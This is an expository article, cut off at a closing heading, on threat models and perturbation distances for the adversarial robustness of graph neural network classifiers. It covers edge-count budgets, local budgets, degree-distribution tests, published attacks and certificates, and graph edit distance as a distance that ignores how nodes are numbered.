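# Threat models and perturbation distances for adversarial robustness of graph neural networks

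## Graph classifiers, adversarial perturbations and threat models

A graph neural network is a neural network whose input is a graph, meaning a set of nodes together with edges that join some pairs of them. In graph classification, the network assigns one class to the whole graph. For example, it may classify a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, as "toxic" or "harmless". It may also classify a program as "malware" or "ordinary software" from its control-flow graph, which records the order in which blocks of code can run. Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2025) give both examples in *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling*. They point out that most research on attacks against graph neural networks concerns node classification, in which the network assigns a class to each node of one graph.

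A classifier is adversarially robust if its prediction stays the same under every small change to the input, including changes chosen to fool it. For graphs, "small" is hard to define. Researchers measure the size of a change in several inconsistent ways, and a classifier can be robust under one measure but not another.

### Graphs and renumberings

Two matrices represent an attributed graph with n nodes. The adjacency matrix A is n × n, with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix X has one row for each node, containing numbers that encode the node's attributes, such as the chemical element of an atom.

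Writing down these matrices requires numbering the nodes, and the numbering is arbitrary. Six nodes can be numbered in 720 ways. A permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in every row and column and 0s elsewhere, represents a renumbering and turns (A, X) into (PAPᵀ, PX). The P on the left reorders the rows of A, and the Pᵀ on the right reorders the columns to match. Two graphs are isomorphic if some renumbering makes their matrices identical, which means they differ at most in how their nodes are numbered.

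The toxicity of a molecule does not depend on which atom comes first in the file. Designers therefore usually build a graph classifier f so that

f(PAPᵀ, PX) = f(A, X) for every renumbering P.

This property is invariance under renumbering. A node classifier instead needs equivariance, which means that reordering the nodes should reorder the predictions in the same way. As Sverdlov (2026) stresses in *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, a symmetry determines which inputs a model must treat as the same, but not which of the remaining inputs it can tell apart. For example, a function that returns "harmless" for every graph is invariant, but it can't tell any graphs apart.

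### Message passing and the readout

Most graph classifiers get their invariance from an architecture called message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, introduced the framework after noticing that at least eight existing models had the same form. Each node v starts with its row of X as a vector h₀(v). Every layer then replaces the vector of each node using the node's own vector and those of its neighbours:

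hₜ₊₁(v) = COMBINE( hₜ(v), AGGREGATE{ hₜ(u) : u is a neighbour of v } )

AGGREGATE acts on a multiset, a collection in which order does not matter but repetitions count. Common choices are the sum, the mean and the maximum. COMBINE is typically a small neural network with learned weights. All nodes share these two functions, so one trained model can process graphs of any size. After k layers, a node's vector depends only on the part of the graph within k steps of it.

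After the last layer, a readout function turns the multiset of node vectors into one vector for the whole graph, and the model uses that vector to compute a score for each class. The readout must also ignore the order of the nodes. Gilmer and colleagues make this a condition of the framework, because otherwise the output would depend on how the nodes are numbered.

### The 1-WL test

The graphs that such a network can tell apart can be characterised using the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman (1-WL) test, a much older procedure for comparing two graphs, also known as colour refinement. The test first gives each node a colour that encodes its features. In each round, every node receives a new colour based on its current colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours, with different combinations always receiving different colours. If the two graphs have different colour counts in any round,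 they are not isomorphic. If the counts agree in every round, the test is inconclusive.

The 1-WL test resembles message passing, and Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proved in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* that whenever a message-passing network gives two graphs different outputs, the 1-WL test separates them too. They show by induction that two nodes with the same colour after t rounds have the same vector after t layers. This holds at t = 0 because colours and vectors both start from the node features. Suppose it holds at t, and take two nodes that share a colour at t + 1. The recolouring rule gives two nodes the same new colour only if they had the same colour at t and their neighbours had the same multiset of colours. By assumption the corresponding vectors also agree, so AGGREGATE and COMBINE receive identical inputs at both nodes and return identical outputs. Two graphs with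 equal colour counts therefore have equal multisets of vectors, and the readout cannot distinguish them.

Neither training nor adding layers gets around this limit. The bound is also tight. Xu and colleagues prove that a network with enough layers separates every pair of graphs that the 1-WL test separates, provided that its aggregation, update and readout never map different inputs to the same output. A sum can meet that condition, but a mean cannot, because it gives the same result for the neighbours {a, b} and {a, a, b, b}, and neither can a maximum, because it ignores repetitions. In practice, networks that average over neighbours did no better than random guessing on graph classification datasets from Reddit where all nodes carry the same feature.

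*Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, 2018) related graph neural networks to the 1-WL test and proposed stronger networks that operate on groups of k nodes. The computational requirements of these networks grow as nᵏ for a graph with n nodes, which has kept them from wide use, according to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026). Robustness research still usually studies ordinary message-passing networks, which cannot distinguish graphs that the 1-WL test cannot.

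### A six-node cycle and two triangles

In the standard example of two graphs that the 1-WL test cannot distinguish, each graph has six nodes. The first graph is a cycle with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–1. The second consists of two separate triangles, one with edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–1 and the other with edges 4–5, 5–6 and 6–4. All nodes in both graphs have the same feature. The graphs are not isomorphic because the first is connected and the second is not.

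In the test, every node in both graphs starts with the same colour and has exactly two neighbours, both of that colour. All nodes therefore receive the same new colour in every round, and the test cannot distinguish the graphs. A message-passing network cannot distinguish them either. For example, if each layer simply adds a node's own number to those of its neighbours and the common feature is 1, each node holds 3 after one layer and 9 after two. A readout that sums over the nodes then returns 54 for both the cycle and the triangles. Other weights would give another number, but it would be the same for both graphs.

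More generally, if every node has two neighbours and all nodes start with the same colour, two graphs with the same number of nodes always end up with identical colours. *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* (2026) uses this fact in a proof. If instead one node in each graph starts with a different feature from the rest, the test distinguishes the graphs in the second round, because that node's two neighbours are adjacent to each other in a triangle but not in the cycle.

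*Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists properties that message-passing networks cannot decide in general, including the length of the shortest cycle, the number of cycles, the diameter and whether the graph contains a group of k nodes that are all neighbours of one another. The cycle and the triangles illustrate this, since they differ in all of these properties, with k = 3 for the last.

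An attacker who replaces the cycle with the two triangles therefore cannot change the prediction of a message-passing network, however badly the network is trained. This is harmless if the two graphs belong to the same class, but if they belong to different classes, the network must misclassify at least one of them.

### Attacks, robustness and certificates

The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes adversarial examples as modified inputs that stay similar to the original, for instance according to some distance, but change the model's prediction in the way the attacker wants. An attack that creates them after training, against a fixed model, is called a test-time or evasion attack. In a training-time or poisoning attack, the adversary tampers with the training data. Günnemann, in *Graph Neural Networks*, explains that poisoning is computationally harder because each candidate change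 to the data leads to a different trained model, so the attacker's optimisation problem includes training the model. He regards poisoning as the natural setting when the nodes to classify already belong to the training graph, which is common in node classification. A graph classifier more often receives new graphs after training, so evasion is the natural setting for it.

Perturbations can come from noise in the data as well as from a deliberate attacker. Günnemann mentions gene interaction networks, which often contain spurious edges because they are built from noisy measurements. The worst case is then how wrong the prediction could become if the errors fell in the most damaging places.

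To state robustness exactly, fix a clean graph G, a distance d between graphs and a radius ε. The perturbation set contains every graph the attacker may substitute for G:

B(G, ε) = { G′ : d(G, G′) ≤ ε }

The classifier f is robust at G if f(G′) = f(G) for every G′ in B(G, ε). The robustness radius of f at G is the largest ε for which this holds. A robust prediction can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every graph harmless is robust for every ε, so a robustness figure means little without the classifier's accuracy.

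An attack searches B(G, ε) for a graph that breaks the condition, usually by trying to maximize the classifier's loss. Finding one such graph refutes robustness at that radius, but a failed search does not prove robustness, because another method might find a graph that this one missed. A certificate is a proof that no graph in the set changes the prediction, so it also covers attacks not yet invented. Checking every candidate is rarely feasible. A graph with 30 nodes has about 128 billion variants that differ from it in at most five edges. An efficient general method is also unlikely to exist. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) show in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* that, for node classification, deciding whether a successful attack exists is NP-complete even for a fixed network, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the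 worst case.

Some definitions of robustness average over the perturbation set instead of covering every graph in it. Ennadir and colleagues call a classifier (ε, γ)-robust if its expected output change, over both the data and the perturbations within ε, is at most γ. They argue that bounding the average also gives some insight into the worst case, since the worst perturbations belong to the same set. This inference is weak, because an attacker needs only one graph that flips the prediction, and one in a million barely changes the average.

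### What a threat model has to settle

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the classifier. Much of this is only implicit in the formula for B(G, ε).

An attacker may be able to add or delete edges, alter node features, or insert nodes, but may not be able to do all of these. For example, a fraudster can open new accounts and befriend strangers but cannot delete other people's friendships. Lu and colleagues make such restrictions explicit by giving each graph a set of "fragile" edges, the only node pairs that the attacker may change. If this set contains only the existing edges, the attacker can delete edges but not add them. This makes the perturbation set smaller, even though the distance and radius stay the same.

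The distance then determines which of the reachable graphs count as near. The usual distance counts changed edges. If it compares two adjacency matrices entry by entry, it treats a copy of G with renumbered nodes as a different graph, possibly a distant one. Ennadir and colleagues avoid this by minimizing the sum of the norms of A − PA′Pᵀ and X − PX′ over all renumberings P. The meaning of the radius ε depends entirely on the distance. An ε of 2 may mean two edges under one definition and two units of a transport cost under another, so radii certified under different distances are not directly comparable.

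A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows about the classifier. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, including its architecture and training data, from black-box attackers, who can at most submit inputs and read the predictions, with grey-box attackers in between. The robustness condition does not depend on this knowledge, because B(G, ε) contains the same graphs for every attacker. Knowledge affects only the chance of finding a graph that violates the condition. A certificate therefore holds whatever the attacker knows. The outcome of an attack experiment, however, depends heavily on the attacker's knowledge, so a classifier that withstands black-box attacks may still fail against a white-box one.

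### Why looking is not enough

Research on adversarial examples developed around images, where choosing a distance was easier. Günnemann cites the well-known case of a subtly altered stop sign that a network read as a speed limit sign, although any person would still see a stop sign. Image researchers limit the change in pixel values and can then check the result by eye. If the picture still shows a stop sign, the limit was tight enough for that picture.

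People can seldom check a perturbed graph by eye. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018) observe in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* that there is no settled definition of an "imperceptible" change to a graph, and Günnemann lists the lack of an agreed notion of similarity among the field's special difficulties. One obstacle is that a drawing depends on where the nodes are placed, so two drawings of the same graph can look unrelated. A drawing with a thousand edges also looks much the same after one is removed. Some small graphs are exceptions. A chemist can read the diagram of a small molecule, and anyone can tell a six-node hexagon from two triangles, although a message-passing network cannot. Even then, seeing that a change is small does not establish that the true class is unchanged, because a single bond may determine the class.

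Instead of relying on human visual judgement, some attack studies accept a perturbed graph only if its node degrees (the number of neighbours each node has) still follow roughly the same power law as in the original graph. This rules out crude manipulations, but the criterion is still the researcher's choice, and human viewers cannot confirm it by looking at the graph.

### Metrics, pseudometrics and Lipschitz constants

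A metric is a distance d with three properties: d(x, y) is zero when x = y and positive otherwise, d(x, y) = d(y, x), and d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). The last property, called the triangle inequality, means that going from x to z through y is never shorter than going directly.

A pseudometric satisfies the same rules as a metric, except that it may be zero between different objects. One example is the difference in the number of edges, which is zero for any two graphs with equally many edges. Pseudometrics are often desirable because a distance that ignores the numbering of nodes must be zero between (A, X) and (PAPᵀ, PX), which are different pairs of matrices. Such a distance is a pseudometric on matrices even if it separates all non-isomorphic graphs.

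The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change. In symbols, it is the smallest L such that

|g(G) − g(G′)| ≤ L · d(G, G′) for all graphs G and G′.

Such a bound gives a robustness certificate. Let g(G) be the margin, the score of the class predicted for G minus the highest score among the other classes. The prediction stays the same as long as this margin is positive. Moving from G to G′ lowers the margin by at most L · d(G, G′), so the prediction is the same for every graph closer to G than g(G)/L. With a margin of 0.6 and L = 0.2, that distance is 3. The certificate can be conservative because L reflects the steepest change anywhere among all graphs, and the scores may change much more slowly near G.

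Ennadir and colleagues derive bounds of this kind for perturbed node features in graph convolutional networks, a common message-passing design. With a summing readout, the output changes by at most ε times the product of the weight matrices' norms, times a weighted count of the walks in the graph. This bound therefore grows with the density of the graph, even if the weights stay the same. With an averaging readout, the bound is divided by the number of nodes.

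A Lipschitz constant depends on the input distance, and the same network can have a small constant under one distance and no finite constant under another. For example, a pseudometric d can assign d(G, G′) = 0 to two distinct graphs. The Lipschitz inequality then requires g(G) = g(G′), so a network g that gives the two graphs different outputs has no finite Lipschitz constant with respect to d.

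## Budgets that count changed edges and features

Most research on the robustness of graph neural networks measures a perturbation by counting its changes. The attacker may flip up to Δ pairs of nodes, where a flip deletes the edge between two nodes if they have one and inserts an edge if they do not. For an undirected graph with adjacency matrix A, the perturbation set contains every graph on the same nodes whose matrix A′ satisfies

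Σ |Aᵤᵥ − A′ᵤᵥ| ≤ Δ, summed over all pairs u < v.

The global budget Δ limits the number of undirected edges that can be changed. Each edge takes up two entries of the adjacency matrix, Aᵤᵥ and Aᵥᵤ, so the same limit is 2Δ when counting entries. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) write it as 2Δ in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, which introduced Metattack, a poisoning attack on node classifiers.

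A local budget also limits the changes at each node. At most δᵥ of the flipped pairs may include node v:

Σ |Aᵤᵥ − A′ᵤᵥ| ≤ δᵥ for every node v, summed over all u.

Features need a limit too. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) uses a single budget for edges and features. Its attack, Nettack, targets node classifiers whose features are 0 or 1, and the budget limits the number of flipped edges plus the number of flipped features. One feature therefore counts as much as one edge, which is an arbitrary choice. The sum is even harder to justify for real-valued features, because it adds a number of edges to an amount of change that depends on the feature's units.

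Separate limits avoid this. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) bounds changes to A and to the features independently. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) goes further and gives every feature of every node its own permitted interval. In one of its tests, on Amazon fraud data, only the length of the username could vary, between 1 and 10, since a fraudster can easily choose it. This changed the prediction for 29.1% of the nodes when the network averaged over neighbours.

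### Counting the perturbation set of a 17-node graph

An undirected graph with 17 nodes, the size of a small molecule, has 17 · 16 / 2 = 136 node pairs. With Δ = 3 the attacker can flip none, one, two or three of them, which gives

1 + 136 + 9,180 + 410,040 = 419,357 graphs, including the original.

Now add a local budget of one change per node, so that no two flipped pairs may share a node. Two separate pairs need four nodes, which the attacker can choose in 2,380 ways and pair up in 3. Three separate pairs need six nodes, with 12,376 choices and 15 pairings. The count becomes

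1 + 136 + 7,140 + 185,640 = 192,917 graphs.

The local budget removes just over half of the set here, and it removes a larger share as Δ grows. Seventeen nodes form at most eight pairs with no node in common, so raising the global budget above eight would add nothing to the set.

A computer can run a small classifier on all 419,357 graphs to check whether it is robust at this radius. This soon becomes impractical as Δ grows, since the set contains about 374 million graphs at Δ = 5.

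### Restricting the permitted changes

Many threat models limit both the number of changes and the kinds of change allowed. Suppose the 17-node graph has 18 edges. An attacker who can only insert edges can reach 273,938 graphs within three changes, while one who can only delete them can reach 988. Deletion is therefore much easier to analyse, and Liu and colleagues note that earlier exact verifiers for graph classification handled only deletions, for reasons of tractability. That choice is little evidence of how real attackers behave. Earlier experiments cited by Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* found that insertions tend to do more damage than deletions in node classification.

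Liu and colleagues also allow a more flexible restriction, the list of "fragile" edges described earlier. Nettack instead requires every changed edge to touch one of a few attacker nodes, such as hijacked accounts. With two attacker nodes in the 17-node graph, 31 of the 136 node pairs can change, and a budget of three flips allows 4,992 graphs.

Rewiring moves edges without changing their number. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* by Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) counts inserting or deleting an edge as 1 and moving an edge as 2, since a move is one deletion and one insertion. Degree-preserving rewiring also requires every node to keep its number of neighbours. The basic step replaces two edges a–b and c–d with a–c and b–d, provided that neither new edge already exists. This takes four flips, and no smaller change preserves all degrees. Therefore,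 of the 419,357 graphs above, only the original has the original degree at every node.

One such step turns the six-node cycle into the two triangles by deleting edges 3–4 and 6–1 and inserting 1–3 and 4–6. Every node still has two neighbours, but the graph is no longer connected. A local budget of one edge change per node would forbid the step, because each of the four nodes involved loses one edge and gains another.

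In node injection, the attacker adds new nodes with their own edges and leaves the existing nodes and edges unchanged. Zheng and colleagues limit the number of new nodes, the number of edges on each and the range of their features. They consider injection more realistic than modification because anyone can open an account, but changing an existing one requires access to it. This argument applies better to large social or academic networks than to graph classification, where the attacker often controls the whole input. A malware author can edit existing blocks of code as well as add blocks that never run.

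The formula for the global budget also does not apply to injection, because A′ has more rows than A and the entries no longer correspond. The threat model therefore needs a separate count of new nodes. Attaching one new node to the 17-node graph with at most three edges gives 834 possible structures, before the attacker chooses any features.

### Tests on the degree distribution

Zügner and colleagues argued that a budget alone may not keep a perturbation unnoticeable, especially when the attack needs a large Δ. They therefore added a statistical test on the node degrees. The test fits a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree x is proportional to x^(−α), to the clean graph, to the perturbed graph and to the two sets of degrees combined. It then compares how well one shared exponent explains the data with how well two separate exponents do:

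Λ = 2 · (log-likelihood with separate exponents − log-likelihood with a shared exponent).

The attacker may use only graphs with Λ below about 0.004. This threshold is very strict, since two independent samples from the same power law would exceed it 95% of the time. A perturbed graph can pass because nearly all its node degrees are the same as in the original.

Nettack's second test applies to features. The attacker may switch on a feature only if it already occurs elsewhere with enough of the node's present features. In a network of papers, this prevents adding a word that has never appeared alongside the paper's other words. The attacker may always switch features off. Metattack keeps the degree test and adds the condition that no node may lose all its edges.

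A graph can pass the degree test even after its structure has changed substantially. Degree-preserving rewiring always gives Λ = 0, so the change from the cycle to the triangles would pass. *Structack* (2021) adds a test on clustering coefficients, where a node's coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are themselves joined. This test would detect the change, because the coefficient rises from 0 to 1 at every node. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) criticises treating any sufficiently small budget as unnoticeable, and proposes measuring degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree. Assortativity would not detect the change, because all the degrees are equal. Researchers can keep adding statistics, but each one constrains only the property it measures.

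The power-law test makes little sense for graph classification. Its threshold relies on a large-sample approximation, but a molecule, for example, has few atoms, and chemistry limits their degrees to a handful of values. Separately, Zheng and colleagues think the usual notion of unnoticeability in poisoning attacks doesn't account for what defenders can really do.

### The case for local budgets

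Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that global budgets alone permit far too much. Adversarial training repeatedly attacks the current model and trains it on the perturbed graphs. Earlier work that used it for node classification limited only the total number of changed edges. On the citation network Cora-ML, they write, a budget of 5% permits 798 changes, although the average node has 5.68 neighbours and most nodes have fewer than three. An attacker with such a budget can replace entire neighbourhoods.

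The figure 798 appears to count each undirected edge twice. Zügner and colleagues list 7,981 edges for Cora-ML, and 5% of that is 399. The argument holds with either number, since 399 changes are still about 70 times the average degree.

Gosch and colleagues observed that most of the nodes misclassified because of their global attack had more changed edges than original neighbours. They cite earlier work on synthetic graphs in which changes of that size usually altered a node's true class. When they trained a model against this attacker on a small social network, it learned to ignore the edges almost completely, which made it robust to edge changes but defeated the purpose of using a graph network. With local budgets during training, the model continued to use the edges.

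The LR-BCD attack enforces both a global budget and a local budget for each node. It treats each edge flip as a number between 0 and 1 and uses gradients to raise the numbers that most increase the classifier's loss. It then goes through the candidate flips from the largest number down, accepting each one only as far as the global budget and the local budgets of both end nodes allow. After many rounds, it converts the numbers into actual flips. The local budget is usually half the node's degree, rounded down, so a node with one neighbour can't take part in any flips, and a node with two or three neighbours can take part in one.

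With a global budget of 25% of the edges around the attacked nodes, the attack cut the accuracy of a standard graph convolutional network on Cora-ML from 82.5% to 38.0%, or to 48.5% when local budgets also applied. On Citeseer, another citation network, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 38.0% with the global budget alone and to 45.3% with both. Local budgets weaken the attacker, but accuracy still falls sharply, so generous budgets alone do not explain the fragility of these networks.

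One result shows how much these accuracies depend on the search method. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, had 35.7% accuracy on Citeseer under the global attack and 29.4% under the attack with local limits. Every graph that satisfies the local budgets also satisfies the global one, so the worst case under the global budget alone must be at least as severe. The global attack must therefore have missed stronger perturbations that its budget allowed.

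Adversarial training worked best on a model that learns how much to use information from each distance in the graph. Trained with local budgets, this model classified 73.7% of clean Citeseer nodes correctly and 70.1% under the local attack at 25%, compared with 68.5% under the same attack when trained against the global attacker. Under the global attack, global training did better, with 64.3% against 60.9% for local training. Gosch and colleagues conclude that the perturbation set used in training shapes the resulting robustness. However, these gaps are smaller than the reported standard errors of four to five points, and the change in how the models use edges is better evidence.

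They admit that they have no clear method for choosing the best local budget and leave the choice to experts in each application. Their attack could also target graph classifiers, but they did not test this. The argument would need some adjustment there, because no single neighbourhood decides the prediction by definition. Still, a molecule's class can depend on one small group of atoms, and three changes to that group may matter more than three scattered ones. A limit per atom would also exclude some molecules where an atom has more bonds than chemistry permits.

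### Measuring the noise of a link

A count treats all links alike, even those that affect a network very differently. Fang and colleagues propose to quantify the "noise" that a new link between a target node u and another node v would introduce:

noise(u, v) = D(u, v) / √((|N(u)| + 1) · (|N(v)| + 1))

Here |N(u)| is the number of u's neighbours plus one for u itself, and the further +1 accounts for the new link. The denominator comes from the graph convolutional network, which gives less weight to messages between nodes with many neighbours. D(u, v) measures how much the class probabilities of the two nodes differ, as predicted by a substitute network that the attacker trains. For a target with three neighbours, a link to a node with two neighbours has weight 1/√20, or about 0.22, and a link to a node with 14 neighbours has weight 1/√80, or about 0.11, so the first link is twice as noisy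 if D is equal.

On the citation network Cora, adding the noisiest links fooled a graph convolutional network on 74.7% of the target nodes, compared with 90.4% for Nettack. Using the noise score only to shortlist links, then testing those links on the substitute network, raised the rate to 93.6%. The score is informative but does not fully capture a link's effect, partly because each added link changes the effect of the next.

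Fang and colleagues use noise to choose which links to add, but their budget is still a number of links, equal to the target's degree. Capping the total noise instead would make an awkward threat model, because the noise score depends on a trained network, and two researchers with different substitute networks would test against different perturbation sets. The score is also not a distance, because D is a cross-entropy, which can change when u and v are swapped and is usually positive even for two nodes with identical predictions. The proposal also covers only insertions, and only graphs in which neighbours mostly share a class.

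### Why counting persists, and where it fails

Recent papers still mostly set budgets by counting changes. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) uses Nettack and Metattack with their degree test. Liu and colleagues combine global and local budgets, and Gosch, Chen and colleagues count the edges that appear in only one of the two graphs. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 node-classification experiments. Their budget limits the total number of edge and feature changes, as Nettack's did in 2018, and some tests allow only one change.

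A budget that counts changes, such as three edges, is easy to understand, and computing the distance between two matrices takes one pass through their entries. Both kinds of budget are linear constraints on binary variables, one for each changeable pair, and the solvers used for exact verification accept constraints in this form. The count is also somewhat related to the attacker's effort when each change requires a separate action, such as persuading one more stranger to accept a friend request.

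The relation is loose, though, because edge changes differ in their effects. If a single edge joins two triangles, deleting it splits the graph in two, while deleting a side of either triangle leaves the graph connected, yet both count as one change. In MUTAG, a biochemical dataset for graph classification, Liu and colleagues found that inserting or deleting an edge can easily produce an invalid structure, and the budget counts an impossible bond the same as a plausible one. Some certificates assign different weights to different node pairs, but whoever sets the weights then has to justify them.

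The other defect is that the count depends on how the nodes are numbered. If nodes 1 and 2 in the six-node cycle swap numbers, the edges become 1–2, 1–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6 and 2–6. Two edges have been replaced, which counts as two deletions and two additions, so the distance is 4 even though the graph is still the same cycle. The two triangles are also at distance 4 from the original cycle, so the count does not distinguish a renumbered copy of the cycle from a disconnected graph.

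Renumbering nodes also inflates the size of perturbation sets. If the 17-node graph starts with no edges and all its nodes have the same features, the 419,357 matrices within three flips describe only nine different graphs. Most graphs are less symmetric and produce fewer duplicates.

Renumbered copies of a graph do not weaken a certificate if the classifier is invariant under renumbering. If the prediction is the same for every matrix within Δ flips, it is also the same for all renumbered copies of those graphs, however many flips away they are. But when two graphs do not share a numbering, such as two molecules from different files, the number of differing matrix entries is almost useless as a measure of similarity until someone matches their nodes. Graph edit distance addresses this matching problem.

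## Graph edit distance: ignoring the numbering of nodes

If nodes 2 and 3 swap numbers in a four-node path with edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, the edges become 1–3, 2–3 and 2–4. Under a budget on changed edges, this counts as two deletions and two insertions, although the graph is still the same path. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) start from an example of this kind and work out what should count as a small perturbation when a task has symmetries.

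Some numberings look even further away. If the path is numbered 3–1–4–2 from end to end, its edges are 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4, the three pairs that had no edge before, so all six node pairs have changed. Replacing edge 3–4 of the original path with 2–4 changes only two pairs, but it produces a star, which is a different graph. Counting changed pairs therefore places a different graph closer to the path than some copies of the path itself.

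Raising the budget does not help. Twelve adjacency matrices describe the four-node path, and a budget of three edge changes reaches six of them. A budget of six reaches all twelve, but also every other graph on four nodes, from the empty graph to the complete one. A classifier that is robust at this radius has to give every four-node graph the same class.

### Three requirements for a corrected distance

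Schuchardt and colleagues describe symmetries with a group, a set of transformations that contains the one that changes nothing, the reverse of each transformation and the combination of any two. For graphs, the group consists of all renumberings. Write g·x for the result of applying transformation g to input x, so that g·A = PAPᵀ when g is the renumbering P. Starting from an ordinary distance d, such as the number of changed edges, they look for a corrected distance d̂ that meets three requirements for all inputs x and x′:

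1. d̂(x, g·x′) = d̂(x, x′) for every g in the group.
2. d̂(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x′).
3. d̂ is the largest function with these two properties.

The equality puts all renumbered copies of a graph at the same distance. The inequality ensures that inputs that are close under d stay close, so noise and measurement errors still count as small. Requiring the largest such function rules out useless ones, such as the function that is zero for every pair of inputs.

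Exactly one function meets all three requirements:

d̂(x, x′) = min over g of d(x, g·x′).

Schuchardt and colleagues call it the action-induced distance. It is the distance that remains after the best available transformation has aligned x′ with x.

For any x and x′, the equality gives d̂(x, x′) = d̂(x, g·x′) for every g, and the inequality gives d̂(x, g·x′) ≤ d(x, g·x′). So d̂(x, x′) is at most the minimum of d(x, g·x′) over all g. This minimum also has the first two properties itself. Replacing x′ with h·x′ only reorders the transformed inputs, so the minimum stays the same. The group contains the identity transformation, so the minimum is at most d(x, x′). The minimum is therefore the largest permissible function.

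The triangle inequality still holds when the distance ignores node numbering, because applying the same renumbering to two graphs doesn't change the number of edges in which they differ. We can therefore align graph y with x, then align z with the renumbered y, so the distance from x to z is at most the sum of the other two distances. This makes the distance a pseudometric on adjacency matrices, and it is zero exactly when the graphs are isomorphic.

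Taking the minimum over a group of transformations also works for other data. For point clouds, the group contains rotations, shifts and reorderings of the points, and the minimum is the registration distance long used to align three-dimensional scans. If a distance already ignores the numbering, taking the minimum doesn't change it, because all the values being compared are equal.

Schuchardt and colleagues claim to have justified using such distances to define robustness, not to have invented them. Their justification is relative to d, so if counting changed edges is a poor measure of how much a graph has changed, it remains a poor measure under the best alignment of the nodes.

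### The special case of graph edit distance

When d counts changed edges and the group contains all renumberings, the action-induced distance is the graph edit distance:

GED(G, G′) = min over P of the number of node pairs on which A and PA′Pᵀ differ.

Graph edit distance is the smallest number of edge insertions and deletions that turn G into a graph isomorphic to G′. Schuchardt and colleagues count changed matrix entries rather than edges, which doubles the distance for undirected graphs. Limmer and Kriege (2026) state this factor of two in *On the Complexity of Graph Edit Distance in Restricted Graph Classes*.

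Graph edit distance is much older than its use in robustness research, and its general form is broader than the one used there. *A Separator-based Algorithm for the Graph Edit Distance Problem* (Bülte, Mayer and Müller, 2026) lets the user choose how much each insertion, deletion or substitution of a node or edge adds to the distance. The paper lists molecular similarity and malware classification among the applications of graph edit distance. Because node edits count too, the general form also covers node injection. If only edge edits matter, one can instead add isolated nodes to the smaller graph until both graphs have the same number of nodes.

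The edit distance between the six-node cycle and the two triangles is 4. Four edits are enough because the degree-preserving rewiring step described earlier turns one graph into the other. At least four are needed under any numbering. The cycle contains no triangle, so each of the two triangles must include at least one inserted edge. The triangles share no edges, so at least two edges must be inserted. Both graphs have six edges, so at least two edges must also be deleted.

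A formula by Limmer and Kriege gives the same answer. If insertions and deletions of edges cost 1 and nodes are free, then

GED(G, G′) = |E| + |E′| − 2m,

where |E| and |E′| are the numbers of edges and m is the number of edges in the largest subgraph that both graphs contain. The cycle and the triangles share at most two separate three-node paths, with four edges in total, so the distance is 6 + 6 − 8 = 4.

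By contrast, a renumbered copy of the cycle is now at distance 0. Edit distance distinguishes two graphs that no message-passing network can tell apart when all nodes have the same features.

### Robustness for a task with symmetries

Suppose the true class of a graph does not depend on its numbering. Schuchardt and colleagues then call the prediction f(A) robust at radius ε if

f(PA′Pᵀ) = f(A) for every A′ within ε edge changes of A and every renumbering P.

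The attacker edits the graph within the budget and may then renumber its nodes, which doesn't count toward the budget. Since every renumbering can be reversed, the attacker can reach exactly the graphs within edit distance ε of the original. The definition is the ordinary one with edit distance in place of the edge count.

Graph edit distance can also be combined with local budgets. The attacker must respect the limit at each node while editing, and renumbers the nodes afterwards. With six nodes and a local budget of one change per node, the attacker cannot turn the cycle into two triangles under any numbering, because that takes four edge changes, and four changes without a shared node would need eight nodes.

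Some outputs should transform along with the input, as a node classifier's predictions do. Similarly, if a drone's camera image rotates, the trajectory predicted from it should rotate too. The general definition therefore reverses the transformation before comparing outputs:

d_out( f(x), g⁻¹·f(g·x′) ) ≤ δ for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and every g.

Here d_out measures the difference between outputs, δ is the tolerated difference and g⁻¹ is the inverse of g. Without g⁻¹, even a perfect predictor would fail the definition, because its output should rotate with the input. Comparing the two outputs under their best alignment would be too lenient, because a model that rotated its predictions arbitrarily would pass. In graph classification, the class is the same under every numbering, so g⁻¹ has no effect and this definition reduces to the first.

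This definition requires knowing the task's symmetry group in advance, but the model may not have those symmetries. At ε = 0, the condition limits how far the model departs from them. If the task has no symmetries, the definition reduces to traditional robustness.

### Why an invariant classifier needs no new test

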